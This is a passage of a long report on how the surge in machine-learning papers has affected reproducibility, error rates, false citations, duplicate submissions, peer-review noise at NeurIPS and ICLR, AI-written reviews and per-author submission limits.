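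These failures reflect the agents' limits more than flaws in the papers. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In an earlier effort, described in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. The best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 15% of the papers that came without code.

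Authors can often explain why a reproducibility check failed. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent's audit of all 133 experimental tables and figures in 36 papers at STAI-X 2026, a smaller conference. The agent's first check failed for 85 of the tables and figures. For 68 of those, the authors had nothing to fix, for reasons such as restricted data or experiments that would take the conference too long to repeat. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair across ten papers. They closed all 20 after the authors responded, though some results remained unverified.

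*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) gives the best estimate of how well code supports papers, because its 100 papers were chosen at random. An agent compared each paper with its code, then tried to refute every finding in a second pass. It reported 609 mismatches in the 87 papers with code, 388 of them of medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial. Most mismatches were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Only 8% of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

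A reader who wants to build on a paper with a mismatch has to guess at something, though the mismatch does not make the result false.

### Have papers got worse as the field grew?

To link problems in papers to volume, an audit has to apply the same test to years of low and high volume, and few do. A high rate of problems in one year does not show that growth caused them, because rates can also be high in fields that have not grown as quickly. Economics has had no boom in papers comparable to machine learning's. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%).

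Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check the documentation of 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The number of papers per year grew tenfold over that time. Among papers that report experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, and their number from 305 in 2014 to about 7,265 in 2024.

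These estimates come from multiplying the share of papers in each category by a success rate from an earlier study, not from re-running anything. The rates were 86% for papers with open code and data (six successes in seven attempts) and 33% for those with open data only (five in fifteen). For 2024 this gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or 64%. Papers with private data count as zero, so part of the rise only reflects that fewer papers use private data. Without those papers, the estimates are about 42% for the earlier year and 70% for 2024. The random sample from NeurIPS 2025 also suggests that released code is often incomplete, so 86% may be too high. Sharing did increase, though, during the field's fastest growth.

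*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for clearly verifiable mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers. A second pass removed false alarms. The average paper had 4.7 mistakes, and between a quarter and a third of papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the results. Mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025.

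Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the tool caught 60%. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is about six and a half mistakes per paper. Part of the rise at NeurIPS could come from a rule change that put appendices in the same file as the main text, which gave the tool more pages to search. But the rise also appeared when the tool read only the first ten pages of each paper.

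This audit is the best evidence that published papers have become more careless, but it is much weaker evidence that volume is the reason. NeurIPS submissions grew 2.4-fold over the four years studied, and mistakes per paper rose by 55%. ICLR submissions grew more than elevenfold over seven years, but mistakes per paper rose by only 27%. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a small journal without a yearly deadline, had the highest average of the three, at 5.3 mistakes per paper. If crowding and deadlines produced errors, we would expect it to have the lowest, though its papers may be longer or more mathematical.

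### False references and duplicate submissions

Some recent papers cite works that do not exist, usually because an AI tool made them up. Under ICLR's policy, authors are responsible for whatever such tools write. The organisers of its 2026 meeting built a system to extract the references from every submission and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references and program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed false reference and let authors appeal. ICLR desk-rejected about 4% of submissions for all reasons combined, so at most about 4% were rejected for false references.

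Reviewers often miss false references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched every paper from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one false reference. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025. An independent analysis found at least 53 such papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those accepted.

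Researchers disagree about what a false reference implies about the rest of a paper. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a blog post with a sarcastic title, asks whether conferences should retract the 53 papers or let the authors correct them. The ACL conference at first held that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document, but the association's executive later decided that affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. A false reference proves only that nobody checked the bibliography. An auditor could test whether it predicts worse problems by re-running the experiments in a sample of papers with false references and a sample without.

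Duplicate submissions add to the number of papers without adding any findings. Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, found four kinds at the 2026 AAAI conference:

- exact copies
- rewritten copies, often with identical results under a new method name
- pairs of slightly different solutions to the same problem, tested on the same data but never compared with each other
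- slices of one project, often with a lot of shared text

The third kind most undermines the claims that audits test. The same researchers may report the best result on the same data in each of several papers, though at most one of these claims can be right. They know about the rival methods because they developed them, but they leave them out of the comparison.

AAAI's organisers compared its 22,423 submissions with one another and with those at nine other venues, concentrating on pairs that shared an author. Software scored how similar the titles and abstracts were. GPT-5 then read the full text of the most similar pairs and rated their overlap from 0 to 5, and three people reviewed the worst cases. AAAI rejected a submission only if all three agreed. It desk-rejected 141 papers, 105 for overlap with papers at other venues and 36 for overlap with other AAAI submissions.

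Wagstaff and colleagues think the real number of duplicates is probably in the thousands, which is possible but not yet shown. Within AAAI, GPT-5 rated 298 pairs with a shared author at 4 or 5, involving 545 papers (2.4% of submissions). Of the 21 worst-rated pairs that people then reviewed, only 12 led to rejections. But GPT-5 may also have missed duplicates, since it gave low ratings to some pairs that people rejected and read only 100 of the 5,721 most similar pairs between AAAI and NeurIPS. Even a few thousand duplicates would explain only part of AAAI's growth, because submissions more than doubled in a year.

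### Longer bibliographies and harder abstracts

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, measured the writing in 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. The average bibliography grew from about 11 entries to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 in 2024. Longer reference lists are one factor that lowers the disruption index. Titles in 2024 had ten times as many acronyms per word as in 1987, and authors used 89% of NeurIPS acronyms fewer than ten times, so most never became shared vocabulary.

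Abstracts also became harder to read according to the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences get longer and words gain syllables. The average fell from about 24 in 1987 to between 10 and 13 in 2024. At a constant sentence length, 13 extra syllables per 100 words would lower the score by 11 points. Wider use of technical terms such as "representations" and "optimization" could cause a drop of that size without confusing specialists.

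Six AI models' ratings of the same abstracts did not decline up to 2022 and improved after that. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the ratings reflect how fluent the prose is and do not capture the features that tire a reader. They may be right, but they did not test the abstracts on human readers. The most-cited tenth of papers scored only about two points better on the Flesch scale than the least-cited tenth.

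Rangarajan and Krishnan argue that growth alone can't explain the decline in readability, because other subjects on arXiv grew at comparable rates and remained easier to read. Recent arXiv counts don't fit this claim well, because the main AI categories have grown several times as fast as subjects outside computer science. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out growth as a cause, but a shift towards more technical topics would explain the figures just as well.

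### The argument from rapid progress

AI systems improved enormously in the same years that papers multiplied, so the strongest complaint about paper volume, that it stopped progress, is wrong. The improvement doesn't show that the extra papers helped, because progress had other sources.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the gains due to better methods from those due to more computing power. It used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Methods therefore improved quickly, but the paper found that growth in computing power contributed more to the overall gains.

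In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) then investigated which methods were responsible. The earlier estimate implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient over the period. Removing well-known improvements one at a time in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Experiments at several scales accounted for much more, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with model size.

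If this is roughly right, the typical paper added very little to this kind of progress. Google researchers presented the transformer at NeurIPS in 2017, when the conference received about 3,200 submissions, around a tenth of its 2026 total, so the field did not need today's volume to produce its most valuable method. But that is one case, and nobody could have known at the time which of the 3,200 it would be. The transformer also built on earlier papers about attention, the mechanism that lets a model weigh some parts of its input more than others, and a study that credits only the final method leaves those papers out. Both studies measure only how well models predict text, up to 2023, so they miss later gains from other kinds of training and any paper whose value lies in safety, theory or a new application.

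Rapid progress would also hide moderate harm from surplus papers. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 2.8, as they would if the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months. Effective computing power then grows about 11-fold a year. If surplus papers had slowed the improvement in methods by a tenth, it would grow about 10-fold instead. Nobody could tell the difference from the resulting AI systems, and a small benefit from the extra papers would be just as undetectable.

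Some of the gains may come from unpublished work. Leading AI companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, and their internal experiments may matter more than the conference literature. Their engineers also read that literature and can adopt a method without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot count how many of the extra papers the companies found useful.

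## Experiments on peer review and measures of its load

Growth in submissions could make conferences worse at picking out good papers, even if the papers were as sound as before. NeurIPS has twice tested its selection by having two separate committees judge the same submissions. Both experiments found that acceptance depends a good deal on luck, but they are weak evidence that growth is the reason.

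### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly split the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. These papers' authors answered both sets of reviews, and the conference took any paper that either committee accepted.

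Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version that they ran as program chairs in 2021. They copied a random tenth of the submissions, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each submission, and split them at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the second copy, and submitting authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews.

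| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same share if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Decision reproducibility | 51% | 49% |

Decision reproducibility is the share of accepted papers that a second, independent committee would also accept. It was about half in both years, compared with about a quarter if papers had been chosen at random. The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of all papers, though, because both rejected most of them. The 2014 figure is rough, since each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%.

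The committees agreed even less about the best papers. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers an oral presentation or a shorter "spotlight". In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for these and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. If they had chosen at random, they would have shared about one. The chairs who choose these papers also consider whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which may be harder to agree on than quality. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated from one of Beygelzimer and colleagues' charts that about a quarter of the picks would have matched if the committees had used average review scores alone, compared with 11% of the chairs' picks.

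After the 2021 decisions, the organisers asked the chairs of the split papers why the two committees had disagreed, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

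The 2021 experiment has one known flaw. Some authors put more effort into responding to reviews of the copy with better scores, and for 50 papers they commented on that copy alone. This may be why committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers but 25.8% of the others, and it may also have slightly increased the disagreement between committees.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 submissions had after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, within the margin of error of zero). They could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The near-zero correlation probably understates how well reviewers could identify good papers, because accepted papers have similar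 scores and correlations shrink when one measure varies little. Still, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence (0.25), which Cortes and Lawrence suspect reflects how clearly a paper was written.

More agreement between committees would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. They also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because one committee may accept a kind of paper that another undervalues.

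### The arithmetic of noise

A short formula relates the number of reviewers to how far two committees will agree. Suppose each paper has a true quality, and each reviewer's score is that quality plus an independent error. Set the variance of quality across submissions to 1, and call the variance of a reviewer's error v. Averaging n reviews reduces the error variance to v/n, so the average score has a total variance of 1 + v/n. Two panels have only the paper's quality in common, so their average scores correlate at

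1 / (1 + v/n)

The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014. Arbuzov and colleagues treated this as the correlation between averages of three reviews and solved for v, getting 3 × (1/0.55 − 1) ≈ 2.45. On this estimate, the variance of a single reviewer's error is about two and a half times the variance in paper quality. The last column below gives the total reviewing time for NeurIPS 2026's 30,709 submissions at each number of reviews per paper, assuming two hours per review.

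| Reviews per paper | Correlation between two panels | Correlation with true quality | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 61,000 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 123,000 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 184,000 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 369,000 |

Going from three reviewers to two saves 61,000 hours and lowers the agreement between panels from 0.55 to 0.45. Going from three to six raises agreement to 0.71 but takes another 184,000 hours. Each additional review raises agreement by less than the one before.

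The estimate of v is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The 2014 papers had about 3.6 reviews each, and using that number instead of three gives a v of about 2.9. Cortes and Lawrence estimate from the 2014 scores that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in a reviewer's score is personal opinion, which makes v only about 1. The formula would then predict a correlation of 0.75 between panels of three, well above the measured 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper influence each other, so their errors are similar and don't cancel out. If so, adding reviewers to the same discussion would help less than the table implies.

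### Has selection got worse?

NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, but the committees disagreed about as often in both. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore see no evidence that growth had made reviewing noisier. However, the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a modest change. Given sampling error alone, the true share of split decisions could have fallen by as much as 10 percentage points or risen by as much as 4. Submissions have more than tripled since 2021, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the new scale.

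The most direct evidence on recent years comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates v for five years of first-round scores, which reviewers give before they read the authors' replies. The last column applies the formula to the two columns before it.

| ICLR meeting | Reviewed papers | Reviews per paper | Estimated v | Correlation between two panels |
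|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 2.73 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 3.31 | 0.54 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 0.53 |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 0.50 |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 4.21 | 0.42 |

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by these scores. Decision reproducibility fell from 56% at the 2023 noise level to 47% at the 2027 level. A paper in the top tenth by quality was rejected about one time in eight at the 2023 level and one time in four at the 2027 level.

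Careless reviewing doesn't seem to have caused the rise in v, at least up to 2025. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, when ICLR used the same form and scale. But papers' average scores moved closer together, which raises v because it is measured relative to the differences between papers. The variance between papers fell by a third, and the share of ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%.

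Either the new submissions were mostly middling, or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell which from the ratings. If submissions have become more uniform in quality, a wrong decision near the cutoff does less harm than it used to, because the wrongly accepted paper is more like the wrongly rejected one. If reviewers are instead failing to recognise outstanding papers, that does real harm.

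The sharp drop in 2027 came mostly from changes in how ICLR reviewed. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points in one year. Higher noise accounts for only 0.7 points. Fewer reviews per paper account for 2.5 to 3.1 points, and a new rating scale with four levels instead of six accounts for 1.6 to 2.2. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff. Paper volume plausibly caused the shortage of reviews, but a conference of any size can choose a finer scale. The 2027 ratings date from early November, before ICLR had finished reviewing, so the final number of reviews may be a little higher.

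In final scores, however, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found no significant trend in how far reviewers agreed at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and neither did Arbuzov and colleagues. The results for initial and final scores are compatible because reviewers change their scores after the authors reply, nearly always upwards. Among 2025 papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%, and those whose first scores were well below their colleagues' were the most likely to change them. With these changes, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

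Discussion may correct reviewers' mistakes, or reviewers may simply give in to pressure. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion did almost nothing to bring separate committees closer. NeurIPS's 2025 chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an exchange with authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. First-round scores are therefore probably the better measure of how much independent information reviewers supply, and by that measure ICLR's selection has become noisier. However, the trend covers one conference over five years, and much besides volume changed in that time.

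The text of reviews has not obviously got worse. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, sampled up to 1,000 reviews a year from ICLR, NeurIPS and the ACL conferences' shared review system. They scored each review on how much it contained, how easily authors could act on it, and how closely it referred to the paper. Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst tenth showed a consistent decline.

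The scores agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings of the same reviews, but they reward length and detail, which a language model can easily supply, and they can't show whether a criticism is correct. In a randomised trial presented at the Peer Review Congress, people rating reviews also favoured longer ones, and were about as inconsistent as people reviewing papers. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest one reason so many researchers believe review quality has declined. If the share of bad reviews stays constant while the total grows, more authors receive one and more complain in public.

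### Hours and reviewers

The figure of 184,000 hours for NeurIPS 2026 equals 92 years of full-time work, three-quarters of it on papers that the conference rejected. For ICLR 2027, reviewers had posted 125,048 reviews by early November. These took about 250,000 hours at two hours each, or 375,000 at the three hours that Arbuzov and colleagues assume in their later paper. Neither assumption is based on a measurement. NeurIPS asked its 2021 reviewers how many hours they spent, so its records could supply a better number. The totals also leave out area chairs' work and discussions with authors.

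Six hours of reviewing is little compared with the months that authors spend on a paper. The average load on a reviewer also looks manageable. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each, which is about a day's work at two hours per review. But many of them probably review for several conferences a year.

NeurIPS has so far recruited reviewers about as fast as submissions have grown, keeping roughly nine reviewers for every ten papers. It had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 submissions in 2014, more than 8,000 for 9,122 in 2021, and 20,518 for 21,575 in 2025. The number of submissions per area chair was 13 in both 2021 and 2025. The load on senior area chairs has grown. Each was responsible for about 80 submissions in 2024, according to *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), and for an average of 108 in 2025, calculated from the chairs' figures.

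To fill enough posts, the 2025 NeurIPS chairs accepted people with less experience, including many area chairs who had nominated themselves. They also report that the field now covers so many topics, from statistical physics to psychology, that even experienced reviewers may not be qualified to judge some of the papers they receive. NeurIPS used to rely more on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. After finding groups of authors and reviewers who colluded, and reviewers with fake accounts, the chairs used software for more of the matching, which they think introduced other errors. They then had to spend more time on calibration, which means checking that area chairs applied the same standard. They checked many papers whose scores did not fit the decision, but ran out of time to check them all.

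Reviewer recruitment has fallen behind submissions at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the ACL conferences in several rounds a year. In January 2026 it had 10,518 submissions and 8,633 reviewers. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers for May. Submissions rose by 62%, reviewers by 23% and qualified area chairs by less than 1%, from 1,415 to 1,424. Part of the increase may be seasonal. The organisers responded by assigning more reviewing to authors.

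### Papers that come back

When authors send a rejected paper to another conference, new reviewers assess it from scratch. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found at least 427 in other venues, including 72 at AAAI, whose deadline fell six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions. At ICLR 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers before the decision, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth. At about four reviews each, the withdrawn papers had received nearly 12,000 reviews.

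Nobody seems to have counted the share of submissions that other venues have already rejected, because conferences don't normally share their records. *Science Utopia?* (2026) uses language models to simulate a growing research community whose members can resubmit rejected papers. By the tenth year, resubmissions make up 61% of submissions, and a paper with at least one rejection goes to 3.6 venues on average. The 61% figure depends on how persistent the simulated authors are, so it is an illustration, not an estimate for machine learning.

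Some repeat reviewing corrects mistakes. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* describes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. The rejected paper's senior author said its key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions.

But authors with weaker papers have the same reason to try again. In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected. An author who resubmits a rejected paper unchanged therefore has roughly a one-in-seven chance of acceptance at a similar conference, and a better chance if the paper was close to the cutoff. *Want Better ML Reviews?* argues that authors face almost no immediate penalty for resubmitting papers with serious flaws.

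The first reviewers' criticism can also get lost when a rejected paper is resubmitted. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed resubmitted papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged for ethical problems. Authors made concessions while the reviewers could still affect the decision. After a rejection, those reviewers had no more influence, and the next reviewers might not raise the same concern. Some disagreement between reviewers is inevitable on ethics too. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one flagged 23 for ethics review and the other 22, with only 3 in common.

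Noise, resubmission and overload could reinforce one another, as they do in Bergstrom and Gross's model. A 2026 blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, calls this a "review death spiral". It reports that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to take about 60 days to receive 500 submissions and now takes 19. The submission rate has roughly tripled, but this doesn't show that noise attracted the extra papers. Testing that would require records of where rejected papers go next. Arbuzov and colleagues say they believe in such a loop but cannot show it.

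### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers cope with the load by having a language model write the review. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were written with AI assistance. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites Pangram's estimate that AI wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full, or some 16,000 reviews. The two estimates come from different detectors, and the second counts only reviews written entirely by AI, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

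Russo and colleagues found that when a paper had both an AI-assisted review and one written without AI, and their scores differed, the AI-assisted review had the higher score 53.4% of the time. Among otherwise similar papers near the acceptance cutoff, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Because places are limited, they probably displaced some papers without such a review.

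*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the AI scores did so 71% of the time. Before area chairs made their recommendations, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the chairs which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely AI-written. Human scores may predict the decisions better partly because the chairs trusted them more, which makes the gap weaker evidence against AI reviews.

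The same paper reports that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, which may be the more serious problem. The formula above assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If two of a submission's three reviewers paste it into the same model and get the same error, the three reviews are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and the panel's correlation with the submission's true quality drops from 0.74 to 0.65. An experiment with two committees might miss this loss, because if both relied on the same model, their decisions would agree more often while getting worse.

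## Limits on submissions per author, and what followed

Organisers who cannot recruit enough reviewers can try to reduce the number of papers, usually by limiting submissions per author. Several conferences, a journal and arXiv applied such limits in 2025 and 2026, and where figures are available, submissions kept rising.

### The limits and the reasons for them

The computer-vision conference CVPR limited each author to 25 submissions in 2025 to contain the load on reviewers. AAAI set a limit of 10 for its 2026 meeting, including papers in its special tracks on AI alignment and social impact. Because of the meeting's size, AAAI also expected every author to join the pool of reviewers.

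Under limits ICLR introduced for its 2027 meeting, an author may appear on at most 20 submissions, and on only one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Anyone who has had a paper accepted at one of 25 listed conferences and journals counts as qualified. When abstracts come in, the chairs flag authors who exceed either limit. If those authors are still over a limit at the final deadline, the chairs reject papers at random until everyone is within the limits.

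A newcomer who works with a qualified researcher can therefore submit as many papers as anyone else. But a paper written only by newcomers counts toward each one's limit. If three physics students each lead one project and help with the other two, they can submit only one of the three papers, though they could have submitted all three if each had worked alone.

The ICLR chairs say the limit of 20 is meant to stop people from flooding the conference with poor papers, and to stop experienced researchers from getting around the other limit by adding their names to newcomers' papers on a very large scale. They stress that 20 is not a reasonable number of submissions and find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many. In the call for papers, ICLR also asks newcomers to keep working on a paper if they aren't sure everything in it is correct, and asks experienced authors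 for their "slow science".

In June 2026, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced annual quotas per author, starting in July, because submissions were growing rapidly. Submissions now arrive about three times as fast as before.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators used to decide for themselves when to restrict someone. Boboris explains that before AI tools, moderators could easily recognise the limit on how fast a person could produce independent papers, and they restricted people who were well above it. That limit is no longer clear. arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it works out good practice and improves its moderation tools.

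Moderating each paper has also become harder. The submissions that arXiv received in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. The research institute Data & Society describes moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now receive fluent papers with no substance. They can often spot these papers only by reading closely. The share of papers that arXiv rejects has risen sharply since 2023.

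ICML's 2026 rule targets thin slicing and does not limit the number of submissions per author. The program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that many submissions do not necessarily advance the field but still burden reviewers, and that AI tools make the problem worse. Authors must treat all their ICML submissions as prior work to one another. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must attach anonymous copies. Someone who submits five variations on one idea must therefore explain in each paper what it adds to the other four. If authors break the rule, the chairs may reject the offending papers or everything those authors submitted.

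The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a similar limit on grant applications. Since September 2025, a researcher may lead no more than six in a calendar year. The agency said AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round, though few researchers averaged more than six a year.

| | Meeting or start | Limit | Whose allowance a submission uses |
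|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 2025 meeting | 25 papers | every author's |
| AAAI | 2026 meeting | 10 papers | every author's |
| ICLR | 2027 meeting | 20 papers, at most one of them without a qualified reviewer | every author's |
| arXiv | October 2026 | 2 new papers a month | the submitter's |
| NIH | September 2025 | 6 applications a year | each lead researcher's |

Some journals in other fields are stricter. *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes a policy of the journal *Mind* that allows a corresponding author one article in twelve months. The American Journal of Political Science announced its own cap in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), citing AI's help with many parts of writing a paper. JPART, a journal of public administration, allows three manuscripts a year, but an author may submit the third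 only if the editors sent at least one of the first two to reviewers. This rule penalizes careless submissions more than careful ones, which a flat limit does not do.

These rules all limit individuals, so total submissions can still grow if the number of authors does. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), in force since October 2026, instead limits the total number of papers reviewed to what the available reviewers can handle. Authors get a place by supplying a qualified reviewer or chair, and papers without one enter a lottery for any spare places. The organisers adopted the policy after their May 2026 round, in which 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record and some were spam.

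### How many papers ICLR's limits could affect

When they explained their limits, ICLR's chairs published 2026 figures on submissions that came without a reviewer, which most conferences have not done. About 20% of submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no author on the final reviewing committee. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in total, which implies acceptance rates of roughly 16% for the fully reviewed papers in this group and 31% for the others. About 450 accepted papers therefore had no author on the committee.

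Reviewers at ICLR do not see authors' names, so prejudice against unknown researchers probably explains little of the gap. The papers were presumably weaker on average, or looked weaker to reviewers. But 450 papers is about a twelfth of the 2026 programme, and the chairs say that many papers in this group were excellent.

The chairs' percentages are approximate. A quarter of 3,900 is nearly 1,000 papers, but ICLR reported 779 desk rejections for the whole 2026 meeting, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* lists an unofficial count of 907. The chairs may have included papers they rejected for formatting before making the official count.

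About 40% of the papers with no reviewer among their authors, or 8% of all submissions, had an author who submitted more than one such paper. If these papers came in pairs from the same people, a limit of one would have removed half of them, or 4% of all submissions. With larger batches, the share would be closer to 8%. These estimates are probably too high, because the 2026 figures count papers whose authors did not review, while the 2027 limit applies only to papers whose authors are not qualified to review. For example, someone who had published at NeurIPS but did not review for ICLR 2026 would be counted in the 2026 figures but would not be subject to the limit.

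The limit of 20 affects even fewer people. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's 2026 authors exceeded it, or about 120 people if ICLR had three authors per submission, as ICML did. Many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's, and none had more than 20 papers accepted.

If authors had behaved in 2027 as they did in 2026, the two limits would have removed a small share of submissions. The limits may have mainly deterred people who would otherwise have started submitting large batches, but nobody can count the papers those people did not submit.

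### What happened to submissions

Submissions kept growing despite the limits. ICLR 2027 reportedly received about 60,000, and by early November reviewers had posted reviews of 40,458 papers, more than twice as many as in 2026.

The limits removed at most roughly 19,500 papers, the difference between 60,000 and 40,458 and about a third of the total. But that number also includes abandoned abstracts, withdrawals, desk rejections for other reasons and papers whose reviews were late. AAAI-26 lost a fifth of its submissions between its first count and its official one, so much of ICLR's loss was probably routine. The chairs plan to share data about the outcome with other conferences, and a count of the papers they rejected for exceeding a limit would measure the limits' effect better than the totals do.

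Submissions to AAAI-26 roughly doubled despite its limit of 10 per author. The limit applied only to AAAI, so an author could send ten papers there, have six rejected and then send those six to ICLR. According to a post on the forum CSPaper, AAAI rejected about 13,000 papers in its first phase. By AAAI's timetable, authors were notified of these rejections on September 15, 2025, shortly before the ICLR 2026 deadline.

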